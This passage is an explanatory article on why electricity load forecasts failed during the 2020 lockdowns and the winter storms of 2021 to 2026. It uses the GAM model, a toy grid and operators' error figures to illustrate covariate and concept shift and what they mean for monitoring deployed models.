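# What electricity forecasting failures teach about detecting distribution shift in deployed AI

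## How is electricity demand forecast, and when is a forecasting model out of distribution?

Electricity load forecasting predicts how much power a grid's customers will draw at a given time. Engineers call that demand the load and measure it in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The forecasts matter most to grid operators such as PJM in the eastern United States, ERCOT in Texas and RTE in France, which balance supply and demand over a region. Forecasters fit their models to several years of past load and weather, and in an ordinary month their average error is one or two percent.

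Forecasting models do worse when conditions stop resembling the years they were trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and a model facing cases unlike its training data is out of distribution. This can happen to any machine-learning system. Load forecasting is an unusually good place to study the problem because meters record actual demand soon after each forecast and some operators publish their errors. It also has well-documented failures, above all during the lockdowns of 2020 and a run of severe winter storms since 2021.

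### What a day-ahead forecast decides

Grids can store only part of the electricity their customers need, so power plants have to produce most of it at the moment of use. Most households pay a preset rate and therefore have no reason to use less during a shortage. Operators have to plan for supply to match demand at every moment and location, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *2024 Energy Primer*.

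A mismatch between electricity supply and demand changes the grid's frequency. All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 60 hertz in North America. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the continent's reliability body, compares the grid to a water utility. Power plants are the pumps and frequency is the water level, which rises when there is too much supply and falls when there is too little. Automatic controls on the generators correct the small deviations that happen all the time, but a large one that persists can bring down the whole grid.

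The controls can only use plants that can respond, and many plants are slow. Some need several hours to start or have to obtain fuel first, and once running they may have to stay on for a minimum time. So operators work in two stages, as FERC describes. The day before, they decide which plants to start, which is called unit commitment. On the day, they set each plant's output, with new instructions as often as every five minutes. Operators use the day-ahead forecast, which predicts the next day's load hour by hour, for unit commitment. If the forecast is wrong, they can only use the plants already running, the reserves and any plants that can start quickly.

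If a forecast is too low, too few plants are running, and the operator has to buy expensive power at short notice or start gas turbines, which are quick but inefficient. In the worst case, it cuts off some customers. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays to start plants that aren't needed. *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts* (Hobbs, Jitprapaikulsarn and colleagues, 1999) reported the same two kinds of cost in simulations of a neural-network forecaster's errors.

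The two costs also differ in size. Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021) simulated a small grid with six generators and three battery systems in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*. They generated 10,000 forecast scenarios, spread evenly from 10% below the true load to 10% above it, and computed how much more each cost than a perfect forecast. An under-forecast cost more than an over-forecast of the same size. They then trained one neural network to minimise squared error, the usual practice, and another to minimise cost hour by hour. The second network over-forecast somewhat more often and had a slightly worse average percentage error (5.49% against 5.36%), but its errors added 13.74% less cost.

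A simplified example in *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) shows why. Scheduling a unit of energy costs $10, and failing to deliver one costs $100. If an operator schedules one unit and demand is two units half the time, the average cost is $60. Scheduling 1.1 units lowers the average to $56, even though the extra tenth is wasted half the time. Some operators already deliberately bias their forecasts for this reason.

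PJM's experience in February 2026 fits the pattern. Operators approved 34 "shortage cases" that month, which are intervals when reserves ran short. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026), a monthly presentation to PJM's operating committee, lists load above forecast as a factor in every case, though it does not separate the day-ahead forecast from those made closer to the hour. Most of the cases fell near a morning or evening peak. The average forecast error for the month was an unremarkable 1.76%.

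### One model, term by term

The usual inputs to a demand forecast are the calendar, the weather forecast and recent load. Demand falls at weekends, when offices and factories close, and Mondays and Fridays can differ from the days between them. Cold snaps and heat waves raise demand because people use more heating or air conditioning. Recent load reflects much of what the calendar and weather forecast leave out.

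A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up separate effects of these inputs, and lets each effect be a curve instead of a straight line. EDF, the main French electricity provider, uses a GAM as its lead forecasting tool. Three of its researchers, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, wrote out a version for the national load. Time of day is missing from it because they fit 48 separate models, one for each half-hour. In compact notation, the model is

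$$
\begin{aligned}
y_t ={}& \alpha_{d,s} + \beta_d\,L^{\text{day}}_t + \gamma\,L^{\text{week}}_t \\
&+ f_1(t)+f_2(S_t)+f_3(t,T_t)+f_4(T^{95}_t)+f_5(T^{99}_t) \\
&+ f_6(T^{\min}_t,T^{\max}_t)+\varepsilon_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $y_t$ is the load at time $t$, $d$ is the day of the week, and $s$ indicates whether clocks are on summer or winter time.

- $\alpha_{d,s}$ sets a starting level for each day of the week, with one value for summer clock time and another for winter.
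- $L^{\text{day}}_t$ is the load at the same half-hour yesterday. Its weight $\beta_d$ depends on the day of the week, which makes sense because a Monday follows a Sunday.
- $L^{\text{week}}_t$ is the load at the same half-hour a week ago, with a single weight $\gamma$.
- $f_1(t)$ is a slow trend over the years.
- $f_2$ depends on the time of year $S_t$, which runs from 0 on January 1 to 1 on December 31, and covers seasonal habits that temperature does not explain.
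- $f_3$ is the effect of the current temperature $T_t$. It also depends on $t$, so the response to cold can change over the years.
- $f_4$ and $f_5$ use smoothed temperatures, that is, averages over the recent past in which older readings count for less and less. Buildings cool slowly, so yesterday's cold still affects today's heating. The number 99 marks a longer memory than 95.
- $f_6$ does the same with the day's minimum and maximum temperatures.
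- $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever remains. The basic model treats it as random noise of constant size, an assumption that Obst and colleagues concede is rarely true.

The model has no term for whether people are at work or shops are open. It uses the day of the week as a proxy, which works very well as long as people and businesses keep to their usual weekly routines.

Each $f$ is a weighted sum of simple curve pieces called splines. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that bring the model's predictions closest to past load, with a penalty on bending that keeps the curve smooth. The data determine the curve's shape where there are plenty of past days. At temperatures below the coldest day on record, there are no data, so the model can only extend the curve by continuing its last stretch.

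### How large errors normally are

The standard score for a load forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. If $A_h$ is the actual load in hour $h$ and $F_h$ the forecast, then over $n$ hours

$$
\text{MAPE} = 100\% \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n}\frac{|F_h-A_h|}{A_h}.
$$

The bars remove the sign, so a forecast 2% too high and one 2% too low count the same, whatever they cost.

Smith and Kimmel put PJM's average forecast error for December 2025 at 1.78% over all hours and 1.57% at the daily peaks. On a grid with a load of 100 GW, 1.78% is about 1.8 GW, or the output of two large steam plants. Milder months tend to be easier to forecast, and Smith and Kimmel's figure for October 2025 was 1.02%. In July 2026, the error was 1.60% over all hours and 1.77% at peak, according to Smoker and Kimmel (2026) in *System Operations Report*.

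PJM's staff also explain each day on which the peak forecast missed by more than 3%, and the explanation is nearly always the weather. In December 2025, it was warmer than forecast on one such day, cloudier on another and colder on two more. On July 15 and 16, 2026, cool air and smoke held the load below the forecast. On most of these days, the load model may have been sound but received the wrong temperature as input. An error of this kind is not a sign that the model itself has become inaccurate.

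The French figures exclude weather forecast error because Obst and colleagues fed their models the temperatures that Météo-France actually observed, so that others could reproduce the work from open data. They write that GAMs usually achieve a MAPE of around 1% in France. Their own, trained on data from 2012 to August 2019, scored 1.39% between September 2019 and March 15, 2020, just before the lockdown. The difference between 1.39% and PJM's 1.78% therefore doesn't show that the French model is better. Compared with either figure, an error of 4% or 5% lasting for weeks is plainly abnormal.

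It is less clear how much such an error costs. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis by Ranaweera, Karady and Farmer, who saw little economic gain in reducing the average error below 5%. But PJM's February 2026 shows that a month with a good average can still include serious forecasting problems.

### Kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the load. The data then follow a joint distribution with two factors,

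$$
P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x).
$$

$P(x)$ describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, for example how many January mornings are below freezing. $P(y\mid x)$ describes how likely each load is for given inputs. A forecasting model estimates $P(y\mid x)$, usually its average.

In a covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. In a concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, even if $P(x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey of detection methods, gives essentially these definitions. It also lists label shift, a change in how often each outcome occurs, which matters more for classifiers. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025), because it changes what the model is estimating.

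Covariate shift can be harmless. A winter with twice the usual number of frosty days changes $P(x)$ considerably, but if the training data included plenty of frosty days, the model's forecasts will be as accurate as usual. Problems arise when the new inputs are unlike any in the training data.

### A toy grid

Suppose a grid draws 50 GW whenever the temperature is 15°C or higher, and 1 GW more for every degree below that. The operator's model takes temperature as its only input and has learned this rule exactly, from data in which the temperature never fell below −5°C.

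In case A, it is 10°C outside, and a lockdown closes offices and factories, removing 5 GW of load. The model forecasts 50 + 5 = 55 GW, but the meters record 50 GW.

In case B there is no lockdown, but the temperature drops to −10°C. Below −5°C the true curve steepens to 2 GW per degree, for example because heat pumps lose efficiency and people plug in electric heaters. The model extends its straight line and forecasts 50 + 25 = 75 GW. The true load is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 GW, with the first twenty degrees of cooling adding 20 GW and the last five adding 10 GW.

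| | Case A: lockdown | Case B: extreme cold |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10°C | −10°C |
| Forecast | 55 GW | 75 GW |
| True load | 50 GW | 80 GW |
| Error (forecast minus true load) | +5 GW | −5 GW |
| Error as a share of true load | 10% | 6.25% |
| Inputs compared with training data | ordinary | 5 degrees below the coldest day |

Both forecasts miss by 5 GW. MAPE makes the lockdown error look worse because 5 GW is a larger share of a smaller load. The operator would probably fear the cold-weather error more, because that forecast is too low and every plant is already needed.

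Monitoring only the inputs would not reveal the shift in case A. A 10°C day is ordinary, and the first sign of trouble is the metered load, which arrives after the bad forecast has caused harm. This is a concept shift, but only relative to the chosen inputs. If the operator had included a variable for "lockdown in force", it would have taken a value absent from the training data, and the same event would have appeared as a change in $P(x)$.

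Yesterday's load, an input in EDF's model, is an intermediate case. On the second day of the lockdown, it would be 50 GW. Both 50 GW and 10°C are common values, but their combination is new, so comparing each input with its own past range would not reveal it.

In case B the observer can raise the alarm a day early, because the temperature forecast already shows −10°C. But the alarm can't show the size or direction of the error. If the line had stayed straight below −5°C, the load forecast would have been exactly right. If every heater had already been running at full power at −5°C, the load would have stayed at 70 GW and the forecast would have been 5 GW too high. The observer can't distinguish these two possibilities from case B in advance, because the inputs are identical in all three.

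Case B is hard to classify. It can be described as a covariate shift that exposed a bad guess, with $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged, because the grid would always have drawn 80 GW at −10°C but it had never been that cold. The training data can't confirm this, since they contain no load at −10°C. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the general point that where the old and new inputs do not overlap, the usual measure of change in $P(y\mid x)$ is ill-defined and impossible to estimate from data, and it proposes a replacement. The operator does not need to classify the shift, as long as somebody notices that the model is now extrapolating.

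Suppose the model also gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true load 90% of the time, extending 2 GW to either side of the forecast. The interval runs from 53 to 57 GW in case A and from 73 to 77 GW in case B, and neither contains the true load. If the interval's width is calculated only from noise of constant size, as in the basic GAM, it will be no wider at −10°C than at 10°C.

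A day like this raises three separate questions: whether anybody notices the shift and how soon, whether the stated uncertainty reflects it, and what the operator does about it. The operator might start extra plants, correct the forecast by hand or retrain the model. Success on one question does not guarantee success on the others. A monitor can flag −10°C while the forecast interval stays at 2 GW either side, and an operator can have both a warning and a wide interval and still start no extra plants.

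## Why did forecasts fail when lockdowns began in 2020?

In March 2020, real grids experienced case A of the toy grid. Governments closed offices, shops and schools to slow the spread of COVID-19, and electricity demand fell within days. French demand in the first two weeks of lockdown was 15–20% below that of an ordinary March, according to RTE figures cited in Degremont and Beeker (2020). A forecasting model's usual inputs did not show this change. Temperatures and days of the week still had values that were common in the models' training data.

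That makes the lockdowns the clearest case of concept shift in load forecasting. *DA-LSTM* (2023), which proposes a self-adjusting forecasting model, also discusses them under "concept drift", a common name for concept shift. As in the toy grid, whether this counts as concept shift depends on the choice of inputs. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) added a variable that equals 1 in any week with a lockdown day and 0 otherwise. The model then attributed a drop in load of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany to lockdowns. But nobody could have estimated those numbers in early March 2020, because the estimate requires data from a lockdown.

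### The French model

Obst and colleagues did not update one version of their generalized additive model after training. Its mean absolute percentage error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% between March 16 and April 15. It was still 3.12% from April 16 to June 7, a period that includes the reopening in May. They count from March 16, a day before the lockdown officially started, because people had already changed their behaviour. The test used observed temperatures, so errors in weather forecasts can't explain any of the increase.

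The model over-predicted from the start and kept doing so. Its root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 3,005 MW over the first two days and 2,961 MW over the whole first month.

### Why yesterday's load did not correct the forecast

The model takes yesterday's load and last week's load as inputs, so by the third day of the lockdown it was receiving lockdown data. These inputs probably helped, since demand fell by 15–20% and the model's forecasts were off by only about 5%. An example with invented numbers shows why they could not remove the remaining error.

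Suppose a grid draws 60 GW on weekdays and 50 GW on weekends. A model forecasts each day's load as 0.6 times the previous day's load, plus 0.2 times the load a week earlier, plus a constant for the day of the week. To match normal weeks exactly, the constant must be 18 GW for Monday, because load rises from Sunday's level, and only 4 GW for Saturday, because load falls from Friday's.

Then a lockdown begins on a Tuesday, and every day draws 50 GW. The first forecast is 60 GW, which is 10 GW too high. On Wednesday, yesterday's load is down to 50 GW and the forecast drops to 12 + 30 + 12 = 54 GW. Once the lockdown is a week old, both load inputs are at 50 GW and contribute 40 GW to every forecast:

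| Day | Constant | Forecast | True load | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 18 GW | 58 GW | 50 GW | +8 GW |
| Tuesday to Friday | 12 GW | 52 GW | 50 GW | +2 GW |
| Saturday | 4 GW | 44 GW | 50 GW | −6 GW |
| Sunday | 10 GW | 50 GW | 50 GW | 0 |

More weeks of lockdown would not change these errors, because the inputs are already up to date and the errors come from the constants, which still reflect a working week.

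The French data show much the same pattern. When Obst and colleagues refitted the model to the first month of lockdown, the weights on the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all for Monday, and rose for the weekend, especially Saturday. Their explanation is that the model had learned how each day of the week follows the one before, but under lockdown all days were alike and close to a Saturday. Demand also kept falling during the first weeks, so the load from a week earlier was too high to be a good guide, and its weight fell too.

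Obst and colleagues tried telling the model that every day was a Saturday, an obvious remedy if lockdown days resemble Saturdays. This made the forecasts too low, and the MAPE in the first month was 6.09%, worse than the unchanged model's. The invented grid suggests why. Its Saturday formula includes a drop from Friday that no longer happens, so it gives 44 GW when the true load is 50 GW.

A different version of the idea worked better in New York. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained three neural networks on load and weather from before the state's stay-at-home order of March 22. The networks' errors rose from 2.8–3.2% in normal conditions to 4.5–5.3% over the ten weeks after the order. Training the same networks only on past weekends lowered the errors to 3.9–4.1%. This removed about 30% to 70% of the increase, depending on the network,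 so lockdown demand resembled weekend demand, but only partly.

Portugal offers a cleaner test of recent load as an input. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compared three types of neural network on the country's national load. The most accurate in 2019, N-BEATS, had an error of 2.0% using only the previous ten days of load, with no calendar or weather data. Pelekis and colleagues retrained the networks on data up to 2018, used 2019 to check the settings, and tested them on 2020. In spring 2020, N-BEATS was one of the two networks whose accuracy fell most, even though it received the true load at the end of each day. The least affected network had been slightly less accurate in 2019, and Pelekis and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the old patterns less closely.

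### What happened to the operators' own forecasts

The French and Portuguese figures come from research models. Operators also publish the day-ahead forecasts they actually issue, and those held up better.

Bryson (2020) told federal regulators in *Testimony of Mike Bryson, Senior Vice President* that PJM's daily peaks were 8–10% lower than they would otherwise have been for much of April, and 12–14% lower in the first half of May. PJM reported in mid-April that weekend load had fallen by only about 2–4%, which fits with closed workplaces as the main cause.

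*Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares published forecasts with metered load in seven US markets. PJM's average error was 2.9% in March 2020, against 1.9% a year earlier, even though the March figure includes two weeks of more or less normal behaviour. In April it was 2.8%, against 2.3% a year earlier, so the forecasts had hardly improved after several weeks of new data. The error was still 2.7% in June and fell below the previous year's level only in July.

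The errors probably did little harm. Over-forecasting usually does less harm than under-forecasting, and demand is low in spring. PJM's peak on March 19 was under 87 GW, compared with 151 GW on the busiest day of 2019, according to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day* (2020). An error of 2.9% on 87 GW is about 2.5 GW. In July 2019, PJM's average error was 2.4%, or 3.6 GW on a 151 GW peak. Measured in gigawatts, the lockdown errors were no worse than those of an ordinary hot day. Bryson reported no impact on reliability.

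Across the seven markets, the average error rose only from 2.6% to 3.0% in March and from 2.6% to 3.1% in April. California had the worst month, with an error of 6.0% in May compared with 2.7% a year earlier. New York's published forecasts were more accurate each month from March to July than in 2019, although the state was at the centre of the first wave. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on forecasting was "rather limited".

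### Models that nobody updated

That conclusion doesn't apply to a model left to run by itself. In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) trained a neural network for each of twelve regions on weather, calendar and load data from 2018 and 2019, and tested the networks on the first half of May 2020. The error was 15.0% in Seattle, 14.4% in Chicago and 6.6% in Boston, where 2–4% would have been typical before the pandemic. The networks consistently overestimated load, and their errors were larger on weekdays than at weekends.

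For New York, the network's error was 12.9%, while the operator's published forecasts for May were off by 2.0%. The lockdown was the same for both, but the operator had staff who could intervene and models that took in new data.

Some of the gap must come from the networks themselves. Boston had a lower error than any of the three Texas areas in the test, even though Texas had looser restrictions, so lockdown severity doesn't explain the ranking. The network for France had an error of 22.7%, several times that of EDF's unadapted GAM over a similar period. The network was generic, so its error is a poor guide to how a forecasting model that specialists have refined over years would perform.

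| Region | Forecast | Usual error | Error in lockdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | GAM, not updated | 1.39% | 4.83% (first month) | Obst and colleagues |
| New York | Neural networks, not updated | 2.8–3.2% | 4.5–5.3% (ten weeks) | Wang and Wang |
| New York | Neural network, not updated | 2–4% | 12.9% (early May) | Chen and colleagues |
| New York | Operator's published forecast | 3.2% (May 2019) | 2.0% (May 2020) | Ruan and colleagues |
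| PJM | Operator's published forecast | 1.9% (March 2019) | 2.9% (March 2020) | Ruan and colleagues |

The most extreme case comes from a single building complex rather than a whole grid. In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models on three months of data from each of 13 building complexes in Melbourne and did not update them afterwards. At one complex, a standard neural network's average error rose from about 18 kWh per hour before the first lockdown to about 181 during it. Copying the load from a week earlier would have given an error of 57. Prabowo and colleagues chose this complex for detailed reporting because it had a long record and large swings in load, so it may not be typical.

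However, lockdown load was not inherently hard to predict. At ten of the 13 complexes, the best model's errors were smaller in the first lockdown than before it, and the best model was nearly always one that kept learning. Load varied less when the buildings were half empty, so the new pattern was, if anything, simpler. The frozen models failed because they were fitted to the pre-lockdown pattern.

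### What an operator could have seen, and when

France's earliest warning came from Italy, where a national lockdown began on March 9, a week before French behaviour changed, and electricity load fell visibly. Obst and colleagues later used the Italian data to adjust French forecasts from the first day. The stay-at-home orders were also front-page news, so an operator could suspect without a statistical test that a model built around the working week was about to go wrong.

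On March 17–19, PJM's morning peak came one to two hours later than its models typically predicted, and both the morning and evening peaks were about 5% lower, T&D World reported. The delay was harder to attribute to weather than the drop, because mild weather can lower a peak but doesn't usually make people get up later. By March 23, New England's operator was seeing demand 3–5% below what it expected for the weather, according to S&P Global. The operator's forecasters compared the pattern to a snow day, when schools close and many people stay at home.

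Measuring the effect took longer. PJM's daily peaks were down by 2.2% to 11.5% between March 14 and 24, but that period was also warmer than average, as Energize Weekly's *Electricity demand drops as utilities enact plans to keep lights on* (2020) noted. On March 26, PJM staff were still working on a way to separate the two causes. They solved this with a "back-cast", in which they reran the usual forecasting models with the actual temperatures. This removes weather forecast error, so the remaining gap between forecast and metered load is an estimate of the effect of the closures.

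Tracking the direction of forecast errors, as well as their size, could help detect the change. On a sample of April days, Chen and colleagues found that Germany's published forecasts were on average 3.51% too low in 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020, so anyone who tracked only the size of the error would have seen an improvement.

Forecasters knew which direction to adjust their forecasts but not how much to subtract, and the right amount kept changing. The forecasting manager at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, called it "a cat-and-mouse game" in E&E News' *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*. In France, Obst and colleagues write, the errors were so large that experts had to correct the model's forecasts by hand. The 4.83% error is therefore that of the model alone, not of the corrected forecasts that EDF used.

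PJM's staff had begun correcting their forecasts by March 16. They would normally have expected about 100,000 MW that day, but they lowered the forecast to about 94,500 MW. The actual load was about 95,500 MW. Their correction was slightly too large, but it cut the error from 4.7% to 1.0%, a week before most of the region's stay-at-home orders took effect.

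## Why did forecasts fail in the winter storms of 2021 to 2026?

An extreme winter storm is an example of case B of the toy grid, in which the temperature itself is unusual and the weather forecast shows it days ahead. Three American storms tested load forecasts: Uri in Texas in February 2021, Elliott across much of the country at Christmas 2022, and Fern in January 2026. Before Uri, operators' last daily forecasts were apparently close, but the seasonal plans were far too low. Operators' forecasts were mostly too low before Elliott and mostly too high before Fern.

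### Weather error and load-model error

A load forecast can miss because the weather forecast was wrong or because the load model was. Let $\hat w$ be the forecast weather, $w$ the weather that occurs, $m$ the load model and $y$ the true load. Then

$$
m(\hat w)-y \;=\; \underbrace{\big[m(\hat w)-m(w)\big]}_{\text{weather error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[m(w)-y\big]}_{\text{load-model error}}
$$

The middle quantity, $m(w)$, is a back-cast like those that PJM's staff ran in 2020.

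In the toy grid, suppose the weather service forecasts −8°C and the temperature drops to −10°C. The model forecasts 73 GW, the back-cast gives 75 GW and the true load is 80 GW. The total error is −7 GW, of which −2 GW is weather error and −5 GW is load-model error. The two errors can also cancel. If the weather service had forecast −15°C, the model would have forecast the true load of 80 GW, even though its curve was still wrong.

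Weather forecast errors and load model errors need different remedies. Retraining a load model doesn't fix a bad weather forecast, and a load curve that is too flat in extreme cold stays wrong even when the weather forecast improves. But separating the two errors requires measuring the true load, which the blackouts in Texas made impossible.

### Uri: a good daily forecast and a bad idea of the worst case

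On February 14, 2021, load in Texas reached 69.9 GW, a winter record. At 1:25 the next morning, ERCOT declared its highest emergency level and ordered utilities to cut off customers. From then on, the meters recorded only the power that ERCOT could supply. ERCOT estimates that demand on February 15 would have peaked at 76.8 GW without blackouts and other emergency measures.

According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), ERCOT made two forecasts of the season's peak load before the winter. It expected the peak to exceed 57,699 MW in one winter out of two and 67,208 MW in one winter out of ten. The second forecast was ERCOT's extreme scenario and was higher than any winter load Texas had recorded. The estimated demand exceeded that forecast by 9.6 GW, or 14%.

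The daily forecasts were much closer. FERC and NERC compared the peak forecasts for February 15 with the estimated demand, both for ERCOT and for the southern part of MISO's grid:

| Forecast made on | ERCOT error | MISO South error |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | −8.95% | −17.87% |
| February 11 | −4.60% | −15.16% |
| February 12 | −4.12% | −12.54% |
| February 13 | −0.36% | −5.68% |
| February 14 | −0.05% | −1.17% |

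ERCOT's day-ahead forecast was within about 40 MW of the estimate. That week, its forecasters chose different models for different hours instead of using one model for the whole day, as they normally did.

However, an error of 0.05% is suspiciously small. In its public report on Elliott, ERCOT (2023) labels the 76,819 MW figure an hourly "back-cast". If ERCOT produced it with its usual load models, the error compares $m(\hat w)$ with $m(w)$, and the load-model error drops out. The small difference would then show that the weather forecast was accurate by February 14, but not that the load model predicted demand accurately in such cold. Researchers at Texas A&M University estimated peak demand at more than 80 GW, according to S&P Global (2021). Against 80 GW, the day-ahead forecast was 4% too low.

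Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2023), in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, also had no measured demand, so they used ERCOT's day-ahead forecasts instead. In those forecasts, demand stayed at the level of a hot August afternoon for 72 straight hours, whereas a summer peak lasts three or four hours.

Even with this uncertainty, the planners' range of possible outcomes was much further off than the daily model's forecast. A 4% error in the daily forecast would be poor but not unheard of. The planners' seasonal scenario was 9.6 GW too low by ERCOT's estimate and about 13 GW too low by the Texas A&M figure.

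The 67.2 GW figure may still have been a fair one-in-ten estimate. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M, told S&P Global that Uri was a one-in-75-year event. A one-in-ten forecast doesn't estimate how much higher demand might go in a rarer winter, and ERCOT had no higher load scenario. Dessler blamed ERCOT's practice of using only the past 15 years of weather. For the following winter, ERCOT modelled its peak load on a storm from 2011 and raised the extreme scenario to 72.8 GW, which was still 4 GW below its estimate for Uri.

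### What caused the Texas blackouts

Generator outages were the main cause of the blackouts. Power plants froze, broke down or ran out of fuel, and FERC and NERC found that an average of 34 GW of ERCOT's expected capacity was unavailable for more than two days. Hartley and colleagues found that, until midday on February 17, the power cuts ERCOT ordered roughly matched the additional capacity lost after midnight on February 15.

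ERCOT's own planning figures show that the unexpected outages mattered more than the unexpected demand. Its most severe scenario assumed 82.5 GW of capacity, 14.0 GW of outages and 67.2 GW of load, which left 1.4 GW to spare. Raising the load to the estimated demand of 76.8 GW produces a shortage of about 8 GW, while raising only the outages, to 34 GW, produces a shortage of about 19 GW. A correct load scenario would have shown a shortage, but Texas would have had blackouts even if demand had stayed within the planned range.

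Even a perfect day-ahead forecast would have come too late for most of the long weekend's natural gas purchases. February 15 was Presidents' Day, so traders had to buy most of the gas on Friday, February 12. The three-day forecast available that Friday was about 3 GW too low for ERCOT and 4 GW too low for MISO South.

### Elliott: cold that the training data did not contain

Elliott reached Texas on December 22, 2022, and the eastern states a day later. This time, operators' daily forecasts were clearly too low. The PJM figures below come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), and those for the other operators come from S&P Global (2023). The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid in several central states.

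| Operator | Date | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Error as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | December 23 | 127.0 GW | 136.0 GW | −6.6% |
| PJM | December 24 | 121.7 GW | 131.1 GW | −7.2% |
| ERCOT | December 22 | 67.8 GW | 73.7 GW | −8.0% |
| ERCOT | December 23 | about 71 GW | 73.9 GW | −4% |
| MISO | December 23 | 100.0 GW | 105.9 GW | −5.6% |
| SPP | December 22 | – | 47.2 GW | about −9% |

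PJM's actual peaks include demand response, the load that customers agree to switch off when the operator asks. PJM adds it back to compare the forecast with what people would have used. This adjustment is an estimate. PJM expected its request on the evening of December 23 to remove 4.3 GW, and later calculated from customer data that it had removed about 1.1 GW. S&P Global quotes a PJM peak of roughly 140.5 GW for that day and an error of 8%, but 140.5 GW is more than 10% above the 127 GW forecast it gives.

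FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined 64 forecasts that eight grid operators made one to four days before the peaks of December 23 and 24. Only eight of the 64 were too high. The average error was 11.25% for December 23 and 8.51% for December 24.

Part of the error came from the weather forecasts. ERCOT reported that the cold front reached Texas several hours earlier than forecast and that the temperature fell further. But some of the eight operators ran back-casts, which rerun the load forecast using the actual temperatures, and the results still didn't match the load. This is better evidence of load-model error than anything from Uri, because most of these operators had metered load to compare with. The inquiry does not quantify how much of the error came from the weather forecasts and how much from the load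 models.

The load models' training data included too little extreme cold. PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and Elliott's temperatures were outside the range of that data. Most of the eight operators in the inquiry also used about three years of data. One of them reported temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows. MISO's staff searched past Decembers and found no day with temperatures close to those expected for December 23.

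Extrapolating from milder days underestimates load because heating demand rises more steeply in severe cold. A heat pump moves warmth from the outside air into a house, and in severe cold it needs help from an electric resistance heater, which uses far more power. At −10°F (−23°C), a home with a heat pump can draw up to four times as much electricity as it does at freezing point, according to the inquiry. The speed of the temperature drop also mattered. Heaters normally switch on and off, so only some are running at any moment, but when the temperature plunges and people leave their thermostats unchanged, the heaters run continuously. In parts of PJM's region the temperature fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, compared with the previous record of 22°F in the polar vortex of 2014.

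PJM's training window was too short to include 2014 but did include the lockdowns of 2020, which were a poor guide to December 2022. A short window keeps a model close to customers' current habits and equipment, but it will usually miss weather that comes once a decade. A longer window includes more cold days, but customers had fewer heat pumps on the older ones. Models that quickly gave more weight to new data did better during the lockdowns, but to forecast Elliott, a model needed to retain old and rare cases.

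### A cold holiday

The storm also fell on a holiday weekend. Load usually drops around Christmas, when offices close. PJM's forecasts for past holidays had tended to be too high, so its staff had changed their methods in recent years to correct this. In 2022 the correction lowered the forecast when it should have been higher. Most of the operators in the inquiry expected the holiday to lower load, but the usual drop did not appear in the extreme cold.

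A model that adds up separate effects, as EDF's does, can underestimate demand when a holiday is also very cold. It can learn the holiday effect from mild Christmases and the effect of cold from working days in January. For a very cold Christmas, it adds the two. If people stay at home and heat their houses all day, the sum is too low, even though the training data included both holidays and cold days. PJM's analysts blamed the combination of a holiday and extreme weather, for which they had very few past examples.

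In Texas, a software update made the holiday problem worse by subtracting the holiday effect twice, so ERCOT switched to backup forecasts from outside vendors. On December 20, ERCOT forecast a load of 48.0 GW for Christmas morning. The forecast rose almost every day as the weather outlook changed and ERCOT replaced its models, and reached 58.3 GW on December 24. The actual load was 60.9 GW, so the first forecast was 21% too low and the last was 4% too low.

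New England's operator, by contrast, forecast its peak almost exactly. A spokesperson told S&P Global that there was no single explanation, but noted that New Englanders rely less on electricity for heating and that temperatures there were probably closer to normal, which gave the software more past data to draw on. Both would make a load model more accurate. The operator had more trouble outside peak hours because of errors in the weather forecast. The Arctic air spread further east than predicted, and temperatures were lower than expected.

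### The labels that the blackouts removed

*Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, a presentation to ERCOT's board (Woodfin, 2023), lists three reasons for the low forecasts: the weather forecasts, the holiday effect, and a lack of past load data "without loadshed" for such cold. Load shed is the industry's term for deliberate power cuts. Texas had been through worse cold 22 months before Elliott, but load shed had affected the data from that storm.

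In the previous 15 years, only two days had been colder across Texas than Elliott, and both were during Uri. ERCOT has the temperatures for those days but not the demand, which in machine-learning terms means it has inputs without labels. Its highest metered load during Uri was about 7 GW below the peak in the back-cast.

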